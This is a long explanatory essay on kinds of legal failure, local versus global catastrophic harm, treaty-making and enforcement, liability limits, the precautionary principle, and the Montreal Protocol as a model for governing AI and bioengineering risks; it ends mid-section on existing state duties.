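# Local and Global Legal Failures, and the Case for Stronger International Governance

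## What counts as a legal failure, and how international law is made

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It governs trade, war, diplomacy, the sea and the atmosphere, but it has no parliament, no police force and no court whose authority every state accepts in advance. Since the early 2000s, some lawyers and philosophers have asked whether this system could cope with transformative technologies, which are those able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The usual candidates are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and powerful bioengineering.

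When a law or regulator fails inside one country, the damage is usually limited, other countries can help, and legislators can correct the rule. Advocates of stronger international governance worry that some technologies might allow a failure in one country to harm people everywhere, possibly beyond repair. The debate is about what, if anything, this risk means for international law.

### Five forms of legal failure

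A legal failure is harm of a kind that law exists to prevent, which happens because no rule covered the case, the rule was wrong, somebody broke it, nobody enforced it, or the state concerned had never accepted it.

Each kind of legal failure has an everyday example. A rule may be missing, as when a rental scooter rider knocks down a pensioner on the pavement before any law sets a speed limit for scooters. A rule may be wrong, as when builders follow a code that permits flammable cladding and a block of flats catches fire. People may disobey a rule, as when a man who knows the law and the penalty drives home drunk. A rule may go unenforced, as when a restaurant serves spoiled meat for years because the council that wrote the hygiene rules employs no kitchen inspectors. A rule may also not apply to whoever causes the harm, as when a factory lawfully poisons a village's river from upstream,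 in a neighbouring country that never joined the treaty protecting the river.

These forms of failure need different remedies. More police would have done nothing about the cladding, and a better-drafted statute would not have stopped the drunk driver. The river case has almost no domestic counterpart, because a state can decline a treaty but a citizen cannot opt out of a statute. No state eliminates disobedience entirely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that murder persists even in highly functional states that try to prevent it, and adds that the consequences of this remaining disorder could grow vastly if individuals gained much greater destructive power.

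Surveys of the international rules on global dangers have found several of these forms of failure at once. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, written by the lawyer Grant Wilson around 2012, found almost no international regulation of the gravest risks from bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, which is the scooter problem on a larger scale. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024, first published in 2019) found that treaties covered nuclear weapons and climate change but often lacked clear means of enforcement. On cyberwarfare, it found an agreement on information security with only six member states.

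### How far the harm reaches

A localised failure is a legal failure whose harm stays within a country or region, so the rest of the world can still help and learn from it. When a dam bursts under lax safety rules, the harm is local if the flood stays in one country and regional if it spreads to neighbouring countries. A global catastrophic failure is one whose harm reaches most of the world and is severe enough to threaten civilisation's ability to recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

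Several authors have proposed very different thresholds for a "global catastrophe". Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, as Wilson reports, would count an event that killed 10 million people but not one that killed 10,000. The web page for their book, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, counts 10 trillion dollars of damage but not 10 billion, and allows that some region might escape unscathed. Rhodes and Kemp set the threshold at the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population. Bostrom, alone in 2019, set it higher, at 15 per cent of the world's population dead or world output down by more than half for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 10 million deaths is one person in 800, while 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people.

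The threshold for a global catastrophe affects what we seem to learn from history. Wilson lists the Spanish flu and the two world wars as global catastrophes that have already happened. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent of humanity is more than double the share killed by all three combined. He also notes that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The claim that the world has come through its global catastrophes therefore applies to these events only under the lower threshold.

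The right threshold depends on what it is used for, so no measurement could settle it. Bostrom is open about choosing his to mark when the consequences of keeping the current world order would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He judged that a disaster well short of extinction would meet that test. Someone who feared surveillance more, or valued national sovereignty less, might choose a different threshold. The Future of Humanity Institute gave a range and declined to fix a point within it. For legal repair, the important question is whether any states survive that can send help and rewrite the rule. Death tolls are a rough proxy for that, and the higher thresholds track it more closely.

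Part of the definition of existential catastrophe is also open to argument, although the other part, extinction, has no degrees. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by its actual outcome or by the prospects at the time. If a war left a few thousand survivors with a slim chance of rebuilding, and they did rebuild, the war would not be an existential catastrophe judged by its outcome, but it may well be one judged by the prospects at the time.

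### How states make rules for themselves

International law starts from the consent of states, whereas a national statute binds even the people who voted against it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for giving and withdrawing that consent, and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Negotiators first settle a text, and an international conference normally adopts it by a two-thirds vote, which does not yet bind any state. States then sign. Where the treaty requires ratification, a signature still does not bind the state to the treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, but it does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state gives the other states its consent to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty,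 often after a vote in its national parliament. The treaty enters into force on the terms set out in its text, commonly after a fixed number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention itself, adopted in May 1969, did not enter into force until January 1980.

From then on the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and none may use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. But each state can limit its obligations in several ways. It can stay out, since a treaty creates no duties for an outsider without the outsider's consent. It can join with a reservation, which excludes or modifies a provision as applied to that state, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. It can refuse an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it. So if states discover that a treaty contains a wrong rule and correct it, some of them may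 remain bound by the uncorrected version. A state can also withdraw where the treaty allows it. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. A treaty that one state obtains from another by unlawful threat or use of force is void, so willing states cannot compel a holdout to join that way.

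Custom is the main exception to the need for signed consent. Customary rules arise from what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires it. A rule that began in a treaty can become custom and bind states that never joined the treaty. A few customary rules, called peremptory norms, allow no exceptions, and any treaty that conflicts with one is void. Because custom grows out of state practice, it has had little chance to develop for technologies that are only a few years old.

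Voluntary standards rank below all this and create no legal duty. Rhodes and Kemp give examples from the AI and cyber fields as they stood in 2019: the Tallinn Manual, which offers non-binding advice on the law of cyberwarfare and was endorsed only by NATO members; many sets of AI principles; and a committee of the International Organization for Standardization that could discuss AI standards but had no mandate to deal with catastrophic uses on its own. Companies and governments may follow such documents closely, but they may also stop.

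### The missing enforcer

When a state seriously breaches a treaty, the main remedy under the United Nations convention is that the other parties may, under certain conditions, suspend or end their own duties. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, as it might in a disarmament treaty, any of them may suspend the treaty as regards itself. This is a sensible threat in trade but an odd one for a shared danger, because when one state stops taking precautions, others may respond by stopping too.

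Courts fill only part of the gap. The International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, is the United Nations' court for disputes between states, and it can hear a case only when all parties consent. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts 74 of the 193 UN members as having agreed in advance that any state that has done the same can bring a legal dispute against them. Hundreds of treaties also give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about their own terms. One of them, the Genocide Convention, allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, on the ground that Myanmar owed its duties to every party to the convention, not only to those it had injured. The Court also gives advisory opinions, which carry weight but are not binding.

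If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, the United Nations body with enforcement powers. The Council has never used those powers to enforce a judgment. Garay and colleagues think a likely reason is that each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision, and they see little prospect of change.

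States still comply more often than this would suggest. In one count that Garay and colleagues cite, states appeared to comply fully with 80 per cent of the Court's decisions between 1946 and 1987 and with 60 per cent between 1987 and 2004. They comply less often with provisional measures, the binding orders that the Court issues before final judgment to prevent irreparable harm. Compliance with these orders has been around half, and has fallen in recent years as the Court has taken on more contentious cases. Russia, for example, did not suspend its military operations in Ukraine when the Court ordered it to in March 2022. These cases concern wars and alleged genocides, and states might comply more often in a dispute over a laboratory. Still, states obey provisional measures less than any other part of the Court's work, although these orders most resemble what a global danger would require.

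Garay and colleagues argue that the duty to obey the Court is owed to all states, so any state may act against one that disobeys, including by countermeasures (acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach). This would let more states enforce the Court's rulings without a new institution, but there would still be no general enforcer, and powerful states would presumably remain harder to punish than weak ones.

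### What "stronger" means

Proposals to strengthen international law range from better guidelines to a world government.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Can a state stay outside? | Who answers a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Nobody | Yes | Nobody, apart from critics and customers |
| Treaties that states extend by consent | The parties | Yes | Other parties; a court, if both sides accept it |
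| Treaties with inspection and agreed penalties | The parties | Yes, perhaps at a cost | Inspectors report; the parties impose the penalty |
| Supranational institutions | All members, including those that lost the vote | Only by not joining or by leaving | A common court and the members' own authorities |
| A world authority | Every state | No | The authority itself |

The first two rows cover incremental international law, in which states build on existing treaties, custom and voluntary standards, each by its own consent. Stronger international governance starts in the third row, with binding rules that are backed by inspection and enforcement and aim at near-universal coverage, and extends to institutions that can overrule a state. The European Union is the existing example of the fourth row. The International Court of Justice's *The Court at a glance* explains that the Union's court interprets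 common legislation, rules on its validity and hears applications from individuals, whereas the International Court of Justice hears only states.

Two authors can therefore both ask for more international law and want quite different things. Wilson proposes a flexible, legally binding treaty with a body of experts, based on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. States would still have to choose to join the treaty. Bostrom uses "strong global governance" to mean the ability to secure cooperation reliably even where states have strong incentives to cheat or to refuse to sign. This belongs at or near the bottom of the table.

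Governance can also be strong without being broad. Bostrom's version need cover only the few problems where failure would devastate civilisation, and could leave states to disagree about everything else. On his account, a dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory serve the purpose without any international institution. He argues only that this would work and does not claim that such power would be legitimate.

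There are three main views on how far down the table the world should go. Some argue that states can extend existing law step by step, for instance through framework conventions, which are treaties that set general aims and procedures and leave specific duties to later protocols. Others argue that binding institutions must exist before the danger does. They cite Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had first acquired far stronger means of control. A third group opposes both views, arguing that an authority able to overrule every state would itself create an irreversible failure, because nobody would be outside its control to correct it.

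## Why law can recover from a local failure but perhaps not from a global one

When a block of flats with flammable cladding catches fire, crews from neighbouring towns help to put it out. The residents sue the builder, and other builders notice the size of the damages. Legislators ban the cladding, and officials in countries that still allow it start inspecting towers. People have died because a rule was wrong, but the rule improves within a year or two.

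That recovery was possible because legislators could correct the rule afterwards, courts could make somebody pay, outsiders could help, and other jurisdictions could compare their rules with the one that failed. All four depended on the fire staying local. If the harm reaches everyone, all four weaken, and in the extreme case they disappear.

### Experiments that stay in one state

The best-known argument for comparison between jurisdictions comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 United States Supreme Court case. As Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts, a 1925 Oklahoma statute let a state commission refuse a licence to anyone who wanted to open an ice plant where existing plants already met the need. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law, and the Court ruled in his favour. Brandeis wrote that one advantage of a federal system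 is that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

The ice business easily met that condition. Brandeis observed that ice plants served small local markets because ice made far away could not compete with ice made locally. If licensing turned out badly, Oklahomans would pay too much for ice, and other states would learn not to license their ice plants. He also made the experiment depend on the choice of the state's citizens, so the people harmed by a mistake could vote to end it.

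Suppose instead that Oklahoma too readily licensed laboratories to work on viruses that spread easily between people. An escaped virus could reach Texas no matter how strict Texas's own rules were. Nobody could then compare an infected state with an uninfected one, and Texans would have been harmed by a policy experiment they never voted on.

Comparing states' safety records could be misleading even before a pathogen escaped. A state whose laboratories had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a pandemic would still avoid one in about nine decades out of ten. Its record would usually look as clean as that of a state with one two-hundredth of the risk, and its laboratories would probably be cheaper to run. Anyone choosing between the two states' rules based on past results would have reason to copy the laxer ones.

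### Learning from the first failure

During the Depression, some people wanted to extend such licensing to whole industries. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether they were right and that the remedy might prove worse than the disease. He saw this uncertainty as a reason to let states try, because trial and error had served science and invention well for two centuries. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to go ahead, provided that people can learn from a mistake and undo it.

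In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the American lawyer Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that the best reason to take precautions against rare catastrophes before any harm has occurred is that nobody can learn from experience with them. He thinks uncertainty is a weaker reason.

Often only one of the two reasons applies. The side effects of a new painkiller are uncertain, but doctors can watch for them in the first patients, and regulators can withdraw the drug. If physicists knew that an experiment had exactly a one in a thousand chance of destroying the Earth, there would be no uncertainty about the odds, but nobody would survive an accident to learn from it. On Wiener's reasoning, the experiment calls for precaution more clearly than the painkiller does, even though scientists know more about its risk.

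Wiener's title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each person sharing a resource gains by taking more, until it is gone. Fishing crews who overfish a bay see their catches shrink, and communities have often responded in time. In a 2005 review of books by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond, Wiener counted the American Clean Air Act among the successes, along with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the gases damaging the ozone layer. The catastrophes that worried Posner, an American judge, might come without such a warning. They included a large asteroid strike, abrupt climate change, a terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen, and a particle accelerator accident that would turn the Earth into a small lump of exotic matter. Scientists can study the traces of past asteroid strikes but have no past accelerator disasters to learn from.

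Political pressure is also weaker before a first disaster than after it. Wiener thinks that people neglect rare catastrophes partly because no example comes to mind. He finds that experts worry about such risks more than the public does, while the reverse is often true for familiar dangers. States have written many treaties after disasters, but those disasters all left states able to negotiate.

He does not conclude that every precaution is worth taking. He suggests in the 2005 review that an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into multiple pieces that are even likelier to hit. If people cannot rehearse a precaution, they also cannot learn from experience that it is flawed.

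### When the injurer cannot pay

Liability law makes people who cause harm pay for it, which compensates the victims and gives everyone else a reason to take care. It works only up to the value of what the injurer owns. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a man with $30,000 will treat an accident that would leave him owing $100,000 exactly like one that would leave him owing $30,000, because he loses everything in either case.

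Shavell's model shows how an injurer's limited assets reduce the care he takes. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, L the loss to the victim, and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. An injurer who is indifferent to risk, and can lose no more than he owns, minimises x + p(x)y. Suppose a $1,000 safety device would cut the chance of the $100,000 accident by two percentage points. The man ought to buy it, since it would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, but he does not, because he has only $30,000 to lose and the device would reduce his own expected loss by only $600.

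Insurance does not reliably solve this problem. If the same man bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never otherwise bear, so he may sensibly buy none. A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if he was careless, works better than strict liability, under which he pays regardless. Because proper care removes his liability under a negligence rule, rather than just making it less likely, some people who could never pay in full will still take proper care. Even this incentive fails when assets are small enough compared with the harm. Shavell's large-scale example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

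The more widely a harm spreads, the further its cost exceeds what the company responsible can pay. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone. The article argues that no AI company is likely to be able to pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

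Governments could not pay either if the harm were great enough. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) writes that potentially catastrophic AI harms would exceed any single state's capacity to regulate or remedy them. Borders complicate much smaller claims too. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. His claim never went ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and law applied.

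In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil observes that no one can sue after human extinction. A company that weighed only its legal liability would therefore ignore the risk of extinction. Its owners would presumably prefer not to die, but Shavell's model omits that deterrent because injurers in it can lose only money. Even so, an owner who considers only his own life ignores the deaths of about eight billion other people.

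Safety regulation and financial requirements are partial remedies. Regulators can set rules before any accident, although they often know less about the risk than the people taking it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell weighed that ignorance against the chance that injurers cannot pay or are never sued. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one. In a later article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, he examined minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance. These can work for drivers or firms that handle hazardous waste, but Weil notes that no plausible insurance policy would cover a large enough catastrophe.

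In an essay for Noema, Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, its developer should pay for the related uninsurable risks it took. This would restore some deterrence, as long as a smaller accident comes first and a court can estimate how much worse it might have been.

### Help from people who escaped the harm

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet doctors converged on the area, the patients with the highest radiation doses went to Moscow for treatment, and an American physician came to help. Governments also arrange such help in advance. Tran cites the European Union's Civil Protection Mechanism, which obliges member states to send support and share resources quickly in an emergency, and the International Monetary Fund, which governments have used to stabilise exchange rates and coordinate their response to financial crises.

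Mutual aid agreements between states resemble insurance. Each state contributes in ordinary years and draws on the others in a bad one. An insurer can cover house fires because only a few of its customers' houses burn in any week. If they all burned on the same night, it could pay very few of the claims. Similarly, states cannot send one another doctors when every hospital is full.

Foreign governments can also help a ruined country rebuild its courts and ministries by lending it judges, engineers and money. The survivors of a global collapse would have to rebuild with whatever people, records and equipment remained, and they would probably have to secure food and water first.

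### One per cent, 195 times

Suppose each of 195 states (the 193 members of the United Nations and its two observer states) has a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious legal failure. If the failures are local, the world should expect about two each year (195 × 0.01). If dams burst in two countries as a result, the other 193 can send help and check their own dams.

Now suppose that any single state's failure would harm everyone. The world then avoids a global failure in a given year only if all 195 states avoid failing. If each state has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding failure and the risks are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^195, or about 14 per cent. The yearly chance of a global failure is therefore about 86 per cent, although each state is as competent as before.

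To hold the worldwide risk to 1 per cent a year, each state's annual risk q must satisfy 1 − (1 − q)^195 = 0.01. That makes q about 0.005 per cent, or one chance in 19,400, so every state would have to become about 194 times safer. The task is easier if only a few states could cause the harm.

| States able to cause the harm | Yearly chance of failure in each | Yearly chance of at least one failure |
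|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 195 | 0.005 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 1 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 5 | 0.2 per cent | 1 per cent |

With five capable states, a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent still accumulates to 63 per cent over twenty years. The starting figure of 1 per cent per state is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Real states are not equally careful, and the least careful would contribute most of the danger.

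The calculation also assumes that a failure in one state makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. But failures often cluster, because states copy one another's laws, buy from the same suppliers and relax their rules in the same arms races. Clustering can leave the average at two failures a year but concentrate them in fewer years. Suppose that each state's risk is only 0.1 per cent in nine years out of ten, and 9.1 per cent in the tenth. The average risk is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one failure in a year, averaged over good and bad years, falls from 86 to 26 per cent. If all the states failed together or not at all, that chance would be 1 per cent.

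So when one failure is enough to harm everyone, clustering lowers the risk for a given average number of failures. But it is harmful when failures are local, because the bad year in this example has about 18 of them at once, which leaves fewer unharmed states to help more victims.

If local failures happen twice a year, regulators have about twenty cases to study after a decade. For global failures, they would need about 300 years without one before they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the worldwide risk was below 1 per cent a year (0.99^298 is about 0.05). They could not wait that long to find out whether they had made the world safe enough, so they would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests and near misses.

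### Harm and ruin

Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a policy rule on this kind of compounding. They distinguish localised harm, which is recoverable and can be handled with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, from systemic ruin, which spreads through a connected system and is irreversible. A gambler who loses some of his money can earn more and return to the table, but one who loses his whole fortune can't keep playing.

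Part of their argument is that small risks add up when repeated. A one in ten thousand chance of ruin may look reasonable to take once. If the risk stays the same each time, the probability of ruin reaches 63 per cent after ten thousand repetitions and approaches certainty with more. But if people halved a yearly risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of ruin over all future years would stay below 2 per cent. A society that is quickly becoming safer can therefore survive some risks that would eventually ruin it if they stayed constant.

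Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite, because its effects last forever. Any nonzero chance of ruin therefore carries infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They would require anyone proposing an action that could cause ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

They apply the rule to nuclear power and to genetically modified (GM) crops. They say decision-makers may weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power because, although accidents can do great damage, scientists have studied that damage closely and it stays local at a small enough scale. They want severe limits on GM crops because the plants can cross with wild relatives and spread irreversibly, and their products enter most people's food. According to figures they cite, GM varieties made up almost 90 per cent of the maize and 94 per cent of the soybeans in the United States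 in 2014.

The physician Steven Novella (2014), in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, thought the rule too absolute. He would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth for cheap, clean fusion power, which would reduce other dangers such as climate change. He expected any unintended harm from GM crops to be local and finite. Invasive species, which he considered far riskier than GM crops, can devastate an ecosystem, but a new balance emerges. Giving up GM crops would also mean feeding seven billion people by other methods, which might carry greater risks.

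Infinite costs create a further difficulty, which Wiener raised in his 2005 review. People can imagine more catastrophes if they take smaller probabilities seriously, and if the end of all life has an infinite cost, they have almost no way to decide which catastrophe to guard against first. Posner avoided this by using finite numbers. He valued each life at only $50,000 and counted 12 billion present and future people, for a total of $600 trillion, and still found serious precautions worthwhile. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser likewise want governments to reduce such risks to an efficient level through liability, regulation and taxes on risk. They think trying to eliminate catastrophes altogether is often a mistake.

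Taleb and colleagues reply to the charge that their rule would cause paralysis by pointing out that it covers few cases. Critics say that nothing is perfectly safe and that people risk death whenever they cross a road. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's mistake does not make others repeat it, and may make them more careful. Inventors can still tinker and fail under the rule as long as the failure stays bounded, because a local failure provides information for improvement. The rule also does not restrict vaccination. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and compare relying on GM crops to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Years of safe harvests do not reassure them, because a serious risk can exist for years before it causes harm.

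This is a good answer to the general complaint about paralysis. It is less convincing about GM crops, because it assumes that their worst outcome is ruin. Taleb and colleagues explain how modified genes could spread around the world, but not in detail how that spread would end in irreversible collapse, and they treat the missing account as one more unknown. That standard would make it hard to exempt vaccines, which doctors give to most of the world's children. The exemption makes sense if what biologists know about vaccines counts as evidence of safety, but then what they know about crops should count too.

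This objection does not defeat the remedy that Taleb and colleagues prefer, which is to add barriers, where possible, that stop shocks from spreading. People could then experiment locally, for example in a remote laboratory under strict quarantine, with only local harm. If the barrier holds, outsiders can still help after a mistake inside it, and other governments can study what went wrong. Taleb and colleagues are more wary of other interventions against ruin, which they expect to create new dangers.

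### Reach and recoverability

The contrast between localised harm and systemic ruin combines two questions, how far harm spreads and whether people can recover from it. Separating them gives four cases.

| | Society can recover | Society cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stays in a country or region | A tower fire or burst dam: legislators correct the rule, courts award damages, and neighbours help and learn | The collapse of an isolated society: its own law is lost, but outsiders can learn from it |
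| Harm reaches most of the world | COVID-19 or the 2008 financial crisis: help and compensation run short, but governments can still correct their rules | Human extinction or permanent global collapse: nobody outside the harm can help or learn |

Diamond's account of Easter Island, as Wiener reports it, belongs at the top right. The islanders apparently exhausted their resources and lost their economic and political system as well. Archaeologists dispute that history, but if it is right, other societies could still learn from the failure even though the lesson came too late to help the islanders.

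COVID-19 belongs at the bottom left because it was global but not a global catastrophic failure. It reached nearly every country, and whatever part legal failures played in it, governments, courts and laboratories survived. Outside help was scarce because so many countries needed the same equipment at once, and nobody will repay the United States its $16 trillion in losses. But governments had closed schools and borders at different times and to different degrees, so researchers could compare the results. Because their institutions survived, several countries have been able to hold public inquiries, and states have been able to revise the international health rules, though whether they learned enough is open to argument.

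The same lax rule could produce either outcome in the bottom row. Two laboratories might break the same safety regulation in the same way, but one might release a virus that kills one patient in a thousand and the other a virus that kills half. A government writing the regulation has to decide how seriously to take the second possibility without any record of such a release to guide it. Taleb and Novella faced much the same problem with GM crops. They agreed that ruin is unacceptable in almost any circumstances, but disagreed about whether GM crops could cause it.

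## The view that existing international law can be extended step by step

A government that writes safety rules for a danger nobody has seen yet will probably get some of them wrong. Defenders of incremental international law therefore argue that states should start with rules most of them will accept, and improve those rules as they learn.

### The case for starting small

A strict treaty may protect nobody if the most capable states refuse to sign it. A looser one can bring those states in, and once their officials attend its meetings and file its reports, tightening it is easier than starting again. Human rights law grew in roughly this way. Governments adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law took effect only in 1976. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes this as a conscious choice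 of wide participation over demanding obligations.

Developing law gradually also gives lawmakers time to learn about a technology's effects. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand them, changing it is expensive. Lawmakers who act early therefore risk making mistakes. Chesterman notes that the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. The same flaw in a treaty might last even longer, since each party would have to ratify the correction.

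A single worldwide rule would also leave no other rule to compare it with. According to Chesterman, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), by Institute for Law & AI researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that a patchwork of overlapping institutions suits a world whose states disagree, and lets those institutions experiment and learn from one another. Maas also thinks AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing law covers. For example, maritime law long defined a ship as a manned vessel, so legislators must change that definition before autonomous ships can sail, but they don't need a new law of the sea.

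In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects a patchwork of arrangements to govern AI, for practical reasons. Different groups of states could take on sharing scientific knowledge, widening access to AI and restraining its military use. A few like-minded governments can move quickly on one problem while the whole United Nations (UN) discusses another. Above all, work can begin without a treaty, and the paper expects treaties on many AI issues to be impossible in the short and medium term.

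The same paper concedes that a patchwork has drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a state that dislikes one forum can turn to another. Defenders of the gradual approach accept these drawbacks because they think the realistic alternative is no agreement at all.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The best evidence that international law can handle a global danger step by step comes from the effort to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. No country could protect the ozone above it alone, because CFCs spread around the world wherever they are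 released.

States began with the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, of March 1985, in which they agreed to cooperate on research, share data and take appropriate measures, but did not commit to cutting production of any gas. Two months later British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Diplomats could now add specific duties to an existing treaty, and they agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999 and freeze their use of three halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers.

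Those cuts were too small, and chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under them. But the protocol gave its parties an unusually quick way to correct them. The parties can adjust the size and timing of cuts to any gas already on the protocol's list. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after notification, without new ratification. The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries, while developing countries had until 2010.

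Adding a new gas still requires an amendment that each state must ratify. The adjustment procedure is therefore a modest exception to state consent. Once a state consents to the procedure, other states can outvote it on the details, although it may withdraw from the protocol.

The parties also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 they stopped importing the listed gases from non-parties, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them, so a country outside the protocol would lose customers and suppliers. For poorer countries the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined after states had agreed on the fund.

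Every UN member state now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. In their *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

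### What was easier about ozone

Harm to the ozone layer accumulates slowly, from millions of tonnes of gas. If countries responsible for nine-tenths of CFC use obey the rules, the ozone layer gets roughly nine-tenths of the protection. The cuts agreed in 1987 were weak and left more damage to undo, but the parties still had time to strengthen them.

Partial compliance helps much less when a single accident can cause global harm. In the earlier example, each of 195 states has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a failure that harms everyone. If 175 of them joined a treaty and removed their own risk entirely, but 20 stayed out, the yearly chance of a global failure would fall from 86 per cent to 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). Such a failure would still be more likely than not within four years. By contrast, 20 holdouts from the Montreal Protocol would probably have only delayed the recovery of the ozone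 layer, depending on how much ozone-depleting gas they made.

CFC production was also easy to find. A few chemical companies made the gases, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. The most advanced AI is similarly concentrated. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. But a finished model is harder to keep track of than a CFC factory, because it is a file that people can copy.

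The greatest difference is that chemical companies could sell substitute refrigerants, and DuPont expected to do well from them. The American government estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the switch would cost, so the United States would have gained even by acting alone. AI companies have no equivalent product to move to, because the general ability that makes an AI system dangerous is often what customers are paying for. A government might also see restraint as a loss if it believed its rival would gain a military lead.

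An AI treaty could include the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, trade limits and fund, since none of them depends on the chemistry of ozone. Its parties might, for instance, refuse to sell advanced chips to states outside the treaty. That threat would work only if the states that control the chips had joined first, and they would have less reason to join than the United States had to join the Protocol in 1987.

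### Duties that states already have

States have some duties concerning dangerous technology even if they have signed no treaty on it. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, crossed the border and damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal that settled the dispute held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Later courts and lawyers developed this into a general duty to prevent significant harm across borders.

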